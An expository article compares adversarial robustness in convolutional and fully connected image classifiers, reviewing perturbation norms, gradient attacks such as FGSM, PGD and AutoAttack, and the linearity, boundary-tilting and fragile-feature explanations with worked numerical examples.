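# Whether convolutional networks resist adversarial perturbations better than fully connected networks

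## Convolution, full connection and adversarial perturbation

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Neural networks that label ordinary photographs accurately often misclassify perturbed images, and do so with high confidence. Two basic designs for these networks are the fully connected network, in which each unit has its own weight for every unit in the previous layer, and the convolutional network, whose layers apply the same small filters at every position of the image. If the convolutional design made a network harder to fool, an engineer could gain some protection by choosing it, without changing how the network learns.

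### Perturbations and budgets

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The convolutional network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved each colour value up or down by 0.007 on the network's input scale, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Random noise of similar size rarely has this effect, according to the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), so the error comes from the direction of the change.

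An attacker looks for a change δ to the input x that makes the model misclassify x + δ, while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. Two norms are common measures of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The two norms permit different attacks. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every value at once by up to 8 steps, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. With values scaled to between 0 and 1, changing all of them by the full 8 steps gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Under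 that ℓ2 budget, the attacker can instead change a single value by 127 steps, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. A claim that one network is more robust than another is therefore incomplete without a norm and a budget.

Both budgets are based on the assumption that such a small change does not alter the image's true class. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits poorly reflect what real attackers do. They still defend using these limits, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

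### A convolutional layer is a restricted fully connected layer

Each unit of a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of all the inputs,

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ,

and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers by zero. Training may set every weight in the matrix W independently. Such a layer has no notion of which pixels are neighbours. Shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffle the columns of W to match, and the outputs do not change at all.

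A convolutional layer slides a short filter along the input. Take the five-value signal (2, 0, 1, 3, 1) and the three-value filter (1, 2, −1). At the first position the output is 1·2 + 2·0 − 1·1 = 1. One place to the right it is 1·0 + 2·1 − 1·3 = −1, and at the last position it is 1·1 + 2·3 − 1·1 = 6. A single matrix multiplication gives the same three numbers:

```
| 1   2  -1   0   0 |   | 2 |   |  1 |
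| 0   1   2  -1   0 | · | 0 | = | -1 |
| 0   0   1   2  -1 |   | 1 |   |  6 |
                        | 3 |
                        | 1 |
```

Six of the matrix's 15 entries are zero, and the other nine contain each of the three filter values three times. In a fully connected layer with five inputs and three outputs, all 15 entries could vary freely, whereas this layer has only three free parameters. Layers that process images have two-dimensional inputs and many filters, so their matrices are very large, but they still have this pattern of zeros and repeated values.

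Any convolutional network can be turned into a fully connected network by writing out the matrices of its convolutions in full. The two networks give the same outputs on every input, so they have exactly the same adversarial examples. A large enough fully connected network can therefore be at least as robust as any given convolutional network. Convolution can still change which function training arrives at from a finite set of examples, and any advantage or disadvantage in robustness must come from that difference.

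Three features of convolutional networks could matter and need to be considered separately. Shared weights appear as the repeated entries in the matrix, and they make the layer respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs. If the signal above moves one place to the right, to (0, 2, 0, 1, 3), the outputs become (4, 1, −1), with the old 1 and −1 now one place further along. Small filters appear as the zeros, which limit each output to a few neighbouring inputs. Pooling is a step added to the convolution that replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with their maximum or average. Its extreme form, global average pooling, reduces each filter's whole map of outputs to one number. This discards position and brings the network close to shift invariance, where moving the input sideways or up and down leaves the output unchanged.

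Few convolutional networks consist only of convolutions. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) classified handwritten digits with a network that has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by 2 × 2 pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Like nearly every classifier, it computes its class scores in a final linear layer, as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. In practice, the comparison is therefore between networks that begin with convolutions and networks that have none.

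### How attacks search, and what happens when they search badly

The common attacks use the input gradient, the rate at which the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) changes with each input value. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced to support an explanation of the weakness from linearity, computes this gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

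x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step, it clips every value back into the range from x − ε to x + ε, so the total change stays within the ℓ∞ budget. It usually starts from a random point inside that range. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM relies on the slope at the starting point.

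*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

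Such thoroughness is needed because no one can compute the worst perturbation exactly for a network of realistic size. Researchers instead run a search and count the images on which it fails. Some of those images have an adversarial perturbation within the budget that the search missed, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy, and a weak attack makes the bound loose. In Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, for example, one network classified 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly. With a budget of eight steps in pixel value, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 iterations of PGD and 45.8% under 20 iterations.

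The gap was far larger on one published model that Croce and Hein tested, where PGD with the usual loss left 89.48% of images correctly classified and another attack in their set left none. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues had earlier reduced several proposed defences to near zero accuracy with attacks that use no gradients, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018).

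A gradient attack can fail for purely numerical reasons. When a model assigns a probability very close to 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it changes neither the predicted labels nor the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can distort comparisons of architectures unintentionally, because if training leaves one design with larger scores than the other, the same weak attack will make that design look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. They should normally do worse, so if they do better, masking is the likely reason.

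### Why two architectures are hard to compare

In Goodfellow and colleagues' early FGSM experiments, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits perturbed with a budget of 0.25, and a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images perturbed with a budget of 0.1. Both networks are vulnerable, but the similar error rates don't show which is more so, because the datasets and budgets differ.

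Using the same images and the same attack removes only part of the difficulty of comparing the two designs. Convolutional networks usually classify photographs more accurately to begin with, so the two curves of accuracy against perturbation budget start at different heights. Size is also hard to match, because an experimenter can equalise the number of weights or the number of units, but not both. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, applied at every position of a CIFAR-10 image, has 1,728 weights and 65,536 outputs. A fully connected layer with as many outputs would need about 201 million weights. This mismatch matters because Mądry and colleagues found that size itself affects robustness. A learning rate that suits one design may also suit the other badly, and giving both the same training recipe is not obviously fairer than tuning each separately.

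Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, trained a fully connected network and two convolutional ones, LeNet and ResNet50. They gave the fully connected network 7,500 hidden units so that it would have the same order of magnitude of weights as ResNet50, but they put those units in a single hidden layer, so the two networks differ greatly in depth. ResNet50 trained for 125 passes through the data with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and the fully connected network for 300 passes at 0.01. The only attack was FGSM. These choices do little harm to the paper's own purpose, which was to compare datasets within each architecture, but a reader who uses the experiment to compare architectures cannot tell which difference produced the result.

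The comparison also depends on the measure. Three are common: robust accuracy, the drop from clean accuracy, and the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under a stated attack at a fixed ε, and clean accuracy is the share classified correctly without an attack. The drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, sometimes expressed as a fraction of clean accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models are tested on the same ten images, and that the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example is known exactly, in whole units of 1/255. Model F, which is fully connected, misclassifies four images without any attack; two more have a distance of 4, and the other four have a distance of 12. Model C, which is convolutional, misclassifies one image without any attack; four have a distance of 2, and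 the other five have a distance of 9.

| Measure | Model F | Model C | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 90% | – |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 | 40% | 50% | C |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 10 | 40% | 0% | F |
| Drop from clean accuracy at ε = 8 | 20 points | 40 points | F |
| Average distance, errors counted as 0 | 5.6 | 5.3 | F |
| Average distance, correctly classified images only | 9.3 | 5.9 | F |

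At the usual perturbation budget of eight steps, the convolutional model classifies more images correctly than the fully connected model, but it loses twice as much accuracy and its images are closer, on average, to an adversarial example. At a slightly larger budget, the fully connected model is the more accurate one.

Each of these measures has a weakness. The drop in accuracy is zero for a model that gives the same answer to every image. The score that Kunhardt and colleagues propose, the area under the accuracy curve divided by clean accuracy, has the same defect, because such a model would get the maximum of 1. Average distance can depend heavily on a few images that are very hard to perturb. Robust accuracy at a fixed ε is the easiest to interpret, but it depends on the ε chosen. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that varying the budget moved 17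 published defences on CIFAR-10 by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. The best remedy is to report the whole curve of accuracy against budget, starting from clean accuracy, but few comparisons of architectures do this.

Finally, the comparison must specify how the networks are trained, because the effect of convolution on robustness may differ between standard and adversarial training. Standard training minimises the average loss on unperturbed examples. This objective does not reward resistance to an attacker, so any difference in robustness between convolutional and fully connected networks is a side effect of the architecture. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation that an attack can find within the budget, generating new perturbed examples against the current model as training proceeds. It optimises for robustness directly, so the comparison becomes one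 of how well each architecture can achieve it.

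## The explanation from linearity, and its critics

The view that convolution does not make networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations goes back to some of the earliest experiments on deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked one well-known convolutional network but made most of their measurements on models without convolutions. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to the weighted sum, an operation used in both convolutional and fully connected networks. Their explanation became the best known, but later work found serious problems with it.

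### Digit classifiers without convolutions

Szegedy and colleagues tested six models on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, so each input has 784 values between 0 and 1. Three were softmax classifiers, which compute one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and convert the ten sums into probabilities. These three differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The last was a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a layer of 400 units trained to reconstruct its input.

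For each image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label. To approximate it, they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise

c·|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label),

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1, and adjusted the constant c to get a small change that still succeeded. They measured its size as the root mean square change per pixel, which for MNIST is the ℓ2 length divided by 28. They then showed each model the images perturbed for the others. The table gives the share of training images that each model misclassified.

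| Perturbations made for | Size | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unperturbed images) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
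| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Two layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Every model misclassified all of the images perturbed against it. The fully connected networks failed at about the same size of change as the linear model with weak decay, so hidden layers alone did not protect them. The linear model with strong decay needed changes more than twice as large, but it also misclassified a fifth of the unperturbed test images.

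The evidence for transfer is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Perturbations made for the linear model with weak decay raised the medium one's error to only 1.7 points above its error on clean images. Two of the linear models did slightly better on noisy images than on clean ones, so differences of two or three points mean little here. The highest transfer rates mostly come from the models with the largest perturbations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of perturbation size from that of the model.

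Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves and perturbed the test images to fool a network trained on the first half. A network of a different size, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of the perturbed images. A network of the same size, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.1% of clean test images. When they scaled the perturbations up from about 0.06 to 0.1, the two networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused errors of less than 3%. Networks with no training images in common were therefore sensitive to perturbations in some of the same directions, though the perturbations had to be larger to exploit this.

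None of the MNIST models was convolutional. The paper's evidence on convolution came from AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The attack succeeded on every image tried, and the average size of the change over 64 examples was 0.0065. That is about a tenth of the MNIST values, but the difference cannot be attributed to the convolutions, because the photographs and digits also differ in resolution, content and number of classes.

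Szegedy and colleagues also calculated, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper bound on how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. The bounds were between 2.75 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and between 3.12 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. These figures don't show that convolution amplifies perturbations more, because the layers differ in size and position in the network, and the bounds are very loose. Multiplied together, they give a bound of almost 800,000 for the whole network. A network can be robust even if its bounds are large, although small bounds would guarantee robustness.

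The paper offered only a tentative explanation. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to every image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number.

### How many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that nothing so exotic is necessary. Suppose a model computes the score of a class as a weighted sum of its inputs,

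w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A perturbation δ changes this score by w·δ, the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker sets δᵢ to ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the best perturbation is δ = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

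ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the average absolute weight is m, the score rises by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of input values, n, even though the limit on each value stays the same. Random noise has a much weaker effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every value moves by ε in a random direction and the weights are of similar size, the score typically changes by about εm√n. For an MNIST image, that is about 1/28 of the worst-case change.

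Andrej Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a blog post for a wider audience, reduced the argument to ten inputs:

```
x          2    -1     3    -2     2     2     1    -4     5     1
w         -1    -1     1    -1     1    -1     1     1    -1     1
wᵢxᵢ      -2     1     3     2     2    -2     1    -4    -5     1
```

The score w·x, the sum of the last row, is −3. The model converts a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so it gives class 1 a probability of about 5%. Moving each of the ten inputs by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 5 to the score, which raises it to 2 and the probability of class 1 to 88%. There are 1,024 ways to move all ten inputs up or down by 0.5, and only 11 of them bring the score above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can pick one of the 11 directly. With a thousand inputs, weights of the same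 size and the same starting score, a change of just over 0.003 per input would bring the score above zero.

Karpathy then trained a softmax classifier directly on the pixels of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64. The gradient of a class score in such a model is that class's weights. To get an image labelled as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to it, and the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals. He acknowledged that this was less impressive than fooling a good classifier, because his classified only about 3.0% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

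Karpathy's main point in the post was that the flaw is not specific to convolutional networks or to images. He argued that it also affects speech recognition systems and plain linear classifiers, and that deep networks have it because they are built from linear functions. His experiment supports the claim about linear classifiers, but he did not test speech recognition himself. If models without convolutions also have the flaw, convolution cannot be its only source, but convolutional networks could still be more or less vulnerable than fully connected ones.

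### From weighted sums to deep networks

Convolutional and fully connected layers both compute weighted sums, and the usual nonlinear function between layers either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. A deep network's class scores are therefore exactly linear in the pixels within a small enough region around an image, though not across all images, and the input gradient takes the place of w. If the scores stay linear throughout the perturbation budget, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in one step.

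Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks usually remain nearly linear across the range of an adversarial perturbation, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. This reasoning applies to both convolutional and fully connected networks, but it does not imply that they are equally vulnerable. The damage depends on the sum of the absolute gradient values, which may differ between the two designs.

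The evidence offered for the argument was that FGSM works on ordinarily trained models of several kinds:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network without convolutions | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

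The last two rows don't show which design is more resistant, because the datasets, the values of ε and the units of ε all differ. MNIST pixels are nearly all either 0 (no ink) or 1 (ink), so the two remain easy to tell apart after a change of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, which makes a change of 0.1 a fifth of a standard deviation. The number of inputs, n, also differs. Multiplying ε by n gives 196 for MNIST and 307 for CIFAR-10, so for equal average weights, the effect should be larger on the CIFAR-10 network under the linear argument, despite the smaller ε.

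The direct comparison is between the two MNIST models, neither of which has convolutions. The maxout network made fewer errors than the softmax classifier, but its 89.4% error rate is about what random guessing among ten digits would give. Part of the gap may come from the attack, because FGSM is the worst possible perturbation for a two-class linear model but only approximates the worst one for a maxout network. A stronger attack could have caused the maxout network to make more errors.

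On the linear view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, so a perturbation made for one network should often work on another with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues followed a single image along the FGSM direction and found that the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and that wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. They also trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. Perturbations made for only one of the twelve gave the combined model an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for perturbations made for all twelve together.

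Models that misclassify the same perturbed image often agree on the wrong class, too. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because all networks trained on the same data come to resemble the linear classifier for that data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. Among the examples that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0% of the time. Much of that difference arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. On the examples that each simpler model also got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3% of the time.

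The hypothesis predicts the higher figure for the linear model. But 54.3% is high for a model chosen as a nonlinear contrast, and the RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier about as often, in 53.6% of cases. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The agreement could also come from the digits themselves, since a 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0, and any competent classifier might make the same substitution. The test, which included no convolutional networks, cannot separate these explanations, and they claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes.

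*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linearity assumption directly. A piecewise linear network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each, so if the linear explanation holds strictly, an image and its FGSM example should lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and moving in the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than moving in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation. The result rules out exact linearity over the whole perturbation, but FGSM needs only a slope that stays roughly the same, and a path can cross many boundaries while the slope changes little at each.

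### Larger inputs and tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised a more basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. As the number of inputs n rises, the perturbation's effect w·δ grows, but so does the original score w·x. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions, the ratio of w·δ to w·x stays constant, so larger images are no easier to attack.

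They checked this by training a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, to separate 3s from 7s. They trained one version on the original 28 × 28 digits and another on digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified required a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both correspond to a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier easier to attack.

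This refutes the claim that more inputs always mean more vulnerability. But enlarging a picture is a special case, because each new pixel nearly repeats its neighbours and the terms of w·x add up in the same way as before. If the terms had random signs, they would largely cancel, and the score would grow only as √n while the effect of the worst perturbation still grew as n. The terms largely cancel in Karpathy's example, where the absolute values of the ten terms total 23 but the terms themselves sum to −3. A real network may resemble either case, depending on how its gradients grow with the size of the input.

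Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In both classes, the left half of a 100 × 100 image is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half at least to mid-grey, and by then a person can't tell which class the image belongs to either. The model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, yet it resists any change that a person would call small.

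Their own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. In an invented problem with two inputs, x₁ averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, while x₂ is noise unrelated to the class, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ is right 84.1% of the time, and the centre of each class lies at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ is right 84.0% of the time, but the centres lie only 0.01 from its boundary, because the large weight on x₂ has tilted it towards them. Ordinary test data vary too little along x₂ to reveal this, but an attacker can change x₂ by more.

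They formally define the strength of adversarial examples as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. The SVM for 3s and 7s had an angle of about 4 degrees with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the perturbations went from visible, digit-like shapes to faint noise of the kind that fools GoogLeNet. Karpathy had noticed something similar on ImageNet, where his more heavily regularised linear classifiers had smoother weights and were harder to fool.

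Preprocessing had an even larger effect. After the digits were rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, the linear SVM misclassified only 1.5% of the unperturbed test digits, but perturbations of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ were enough to fool it. Linear SVMs on the same digits thus ranged from fairly robust to extremely fragile. This is another reason not to compare results on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with results on raw digits.

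Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same tilting, caused by overfitting. They had no test of this, and conceded that no one knew how to regularise deep networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt. On this theory, the choice between architectures depends on how much weight each network learns to put on directions in which the images barely vary. Convolutional networks have shared weights and small filters, which restrict the boundaries they can learn, but the theory alone does not determine whether this restriction reduces the tilt or increases it.

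### Fragile features in the data

If tilting comes from overfitting, the directions it uses should be useless on new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them are useful. They define a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes each image within the budget to minimize y·f(x). A feature that is useful but not robust helps the classifier on clean images but can mislead it under attack.

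Suppose the invented problem is changed so that x₂ averages +0.002 in the first class and −0.002 in the second, with the same standard deviation of 0.001. Now x₂ predicts the class better than x₁ does. The best linear classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 2000x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time, up from 84.1%, but its boundary passes within 0.0025 of the class centres. Regularising away the large weight would restore the robustness but lose the gain in accuracy.

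To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. They assigned each class a wrong target class, such as dog for cat. They then perturbed every cat slightly until a standard network classified it as a dog, and labelled it "dog" in the new set. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 43.7% of the ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%. The visible animals all pointed to the wrong class, so anything the network learned from them would have lowered its score. The perturbations therefore contained real information about the target classes.

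Accuracy was higher when the target class was random, at 63.3% and 87.9%. Training on the original data gave 95.3% and 96.6%. The random version is weaker evidence because the perturbations could also carry faint traces of robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that attributes a small amount of the accuracy to such traces.

These results suggest that overfitting is not the whole explanation, since quirks of one training set would not help to classify new images. They also give a simpler account of transfer. Two networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that alters those features makes both misclassify the image. The high agreement between the models in Goodfellow and colleagues' work fits this account at least as well as the linear one.

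The explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues does not cover all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist alongside theirs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the apparent separation between fragile and robust features. It argues that fragile features respond to the same underlying patterns as robust ones and are less alien to people than the perturbations make them look.

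Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial vulnerability does not stem from any specific class of model. As evidence, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Standard training on these images produced a substantially robust network, even when its architecture differed from the original network's. Changing the data can therefore greatly affect robustness while the training method stays the same.

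Their transfer experiment still leaves a role for architecture. They trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with ResNet50. The better an architecture did on the ordinary test set after this training, the more often perturbations made for ResNet50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Five cases are few, but they suggest that architectures differ in how readily they learn the same fragile features. If a fully connected network misses some of the features that a convolutional network finds in photographs, it loses the accuracy they provide but is harder to fool through them. It may still depend on other fragile features. Training a fully connected network on the mislabelled images from ResNet50 would directly measure how far the two designs rely on the same features.

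## Whether a linear final layer is the cause

Karpathy argued in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because of the linear functions inside them. If so, the most obvious possible cause is the final linear layer, which almost all of them have. This suggests a stronger claim, that every network with such a layer is vulnerable on any kind of input. If the layer were the cause, choosing between convolutional and fully connected architectures could do little about the problem. Robust models with a linear final layer would disprove the claim, and vulnerable models without one would show that the layer is not the only cause. Extending the claim beyond images requires separate evidence.

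### What the layers below can do

Write h(x) for the features that reach the final layer when the input is x. The score of class k is wₖ·h(x) + bₖ, and a perturbation δ changes it by

wₖ·(h(x + δ) − h(x)).

The attacker adds δ to the pixels, which affects the features only through the earlier layers. If those layers keep the features constant for every δ within the perturbation budget, the scores stay constant too, whatever the final weights are.

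A tiny network with one input t and two hidden units can do this:

f(t) = 10·max(0, t + 0.1) − 10·max(0, t − 0.1) − 1.

The output is −1 whenever t is below −0.1 and 1 whenever t is above 0.1, with a steep straight line in between. If the two classes sit at t = −1 and t = 1, either input can move by 0.9 without changing the output, and by almost 1 without changing its sign, even though the network ends in a linear layer with large weights.

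Goodfellow and colleagues based a general argument on the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, including one that is flat around every training example. A purely linear model cannot be constant near the training examples and still give them different outputs. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

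In another experiment, they tried a form of adversarial training that perturbs the values inside the network instead of the pixels. When the perturbation is applied to the last hidden layer, only the final linear layer can learn to resist it, and a linear layer cannot represent arbitrary functions of its inputs. They expected the network to underfit in this case, and it did. None of their best results with hidden perturbations involved the last hidden layer. So the final layer would be vulnerable to an attacker who could set its inputs freely, but an attacker who changes pixels can only affect those inputs through the earlier layers.

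Adversarial training worked better with perturbed inputs. It cut a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, even though the network still ended in a linear layer. FGSM is a weak attack, so the error under a stronger one would probably have been higher.

### Two linear classifiers for the same data

Hidden layers are not even necessary for resistance. Take an invented problem with 10,001 input values and two classes. The typical member of the first class is

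v = (1, 0.02, 0.02, …, 0.02),

with one strong value and 10,000 weak ones, and the typical member of the second class is −v. A linear classifier without a constant term chooses the first class when w·x is positive.

One reasonable choice is to set the weights equal to v. The score of the typical first-class input is then 1 + 10,000 × 0.02² = 5. The absolute weights sum to 1 + 10,000 × 0.02 = 201, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by up to 201ε. The attacker can change the label once ε exceeds 5/201, or about 0.025. At a budget of 0.025, the strong value falls from 1 to 0.975 and each weak value from 0.02 to −0.005. The score becomes 0.975 − 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = −0.025, so the classifier gives the wrong answer even though the strong value has barely changed.

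The other classifier puts all its weight on the first value. Its score and the sum of its absolute weights are both 1, so the label does not change until ε reaches 1. Both classifiers are linear and label the typical inputs correctly, but one withstands perturbations 40 times larger.

However, the ranking depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is the score divided by the ℓ2 length of the weights. A third kind of limit restricts how many values the attacker may change, but lets each one move anywhere between −1 and 1.

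| Smallest change that reaches or crosses the boundary | Weights equal to v | Weight on the first value only |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.025 | 1 |
| ℓ2 norm | 2.24 | 1 |
| Number of values changed | 149 | 1 |

Spreading the weight over many values protects against an attacker who can change only a few of them, but if the attacker can change all of them slightly, concentrating the weight on a single value offers protection when that value separates the classes widely.

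Standard training tends to produce the spread-out weights. If training starts from zero weights and uses only the examples v and −v, every gradient step is a multiple of v, so the weights stay proportional to v. Noise in the data also favors using the weak values. If every input value has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the classifier that uses only the first value is right 97.7% of the time, while the one with weights v makes about four mistakes in a million. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the first classifier's accuracy drops only to 97.4%, but the second one's drops to about 18%. Each weak value predicts the class poorly on its own, but together they predict it very well, and an attacker can reverse all of them. They are extreme cases of the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

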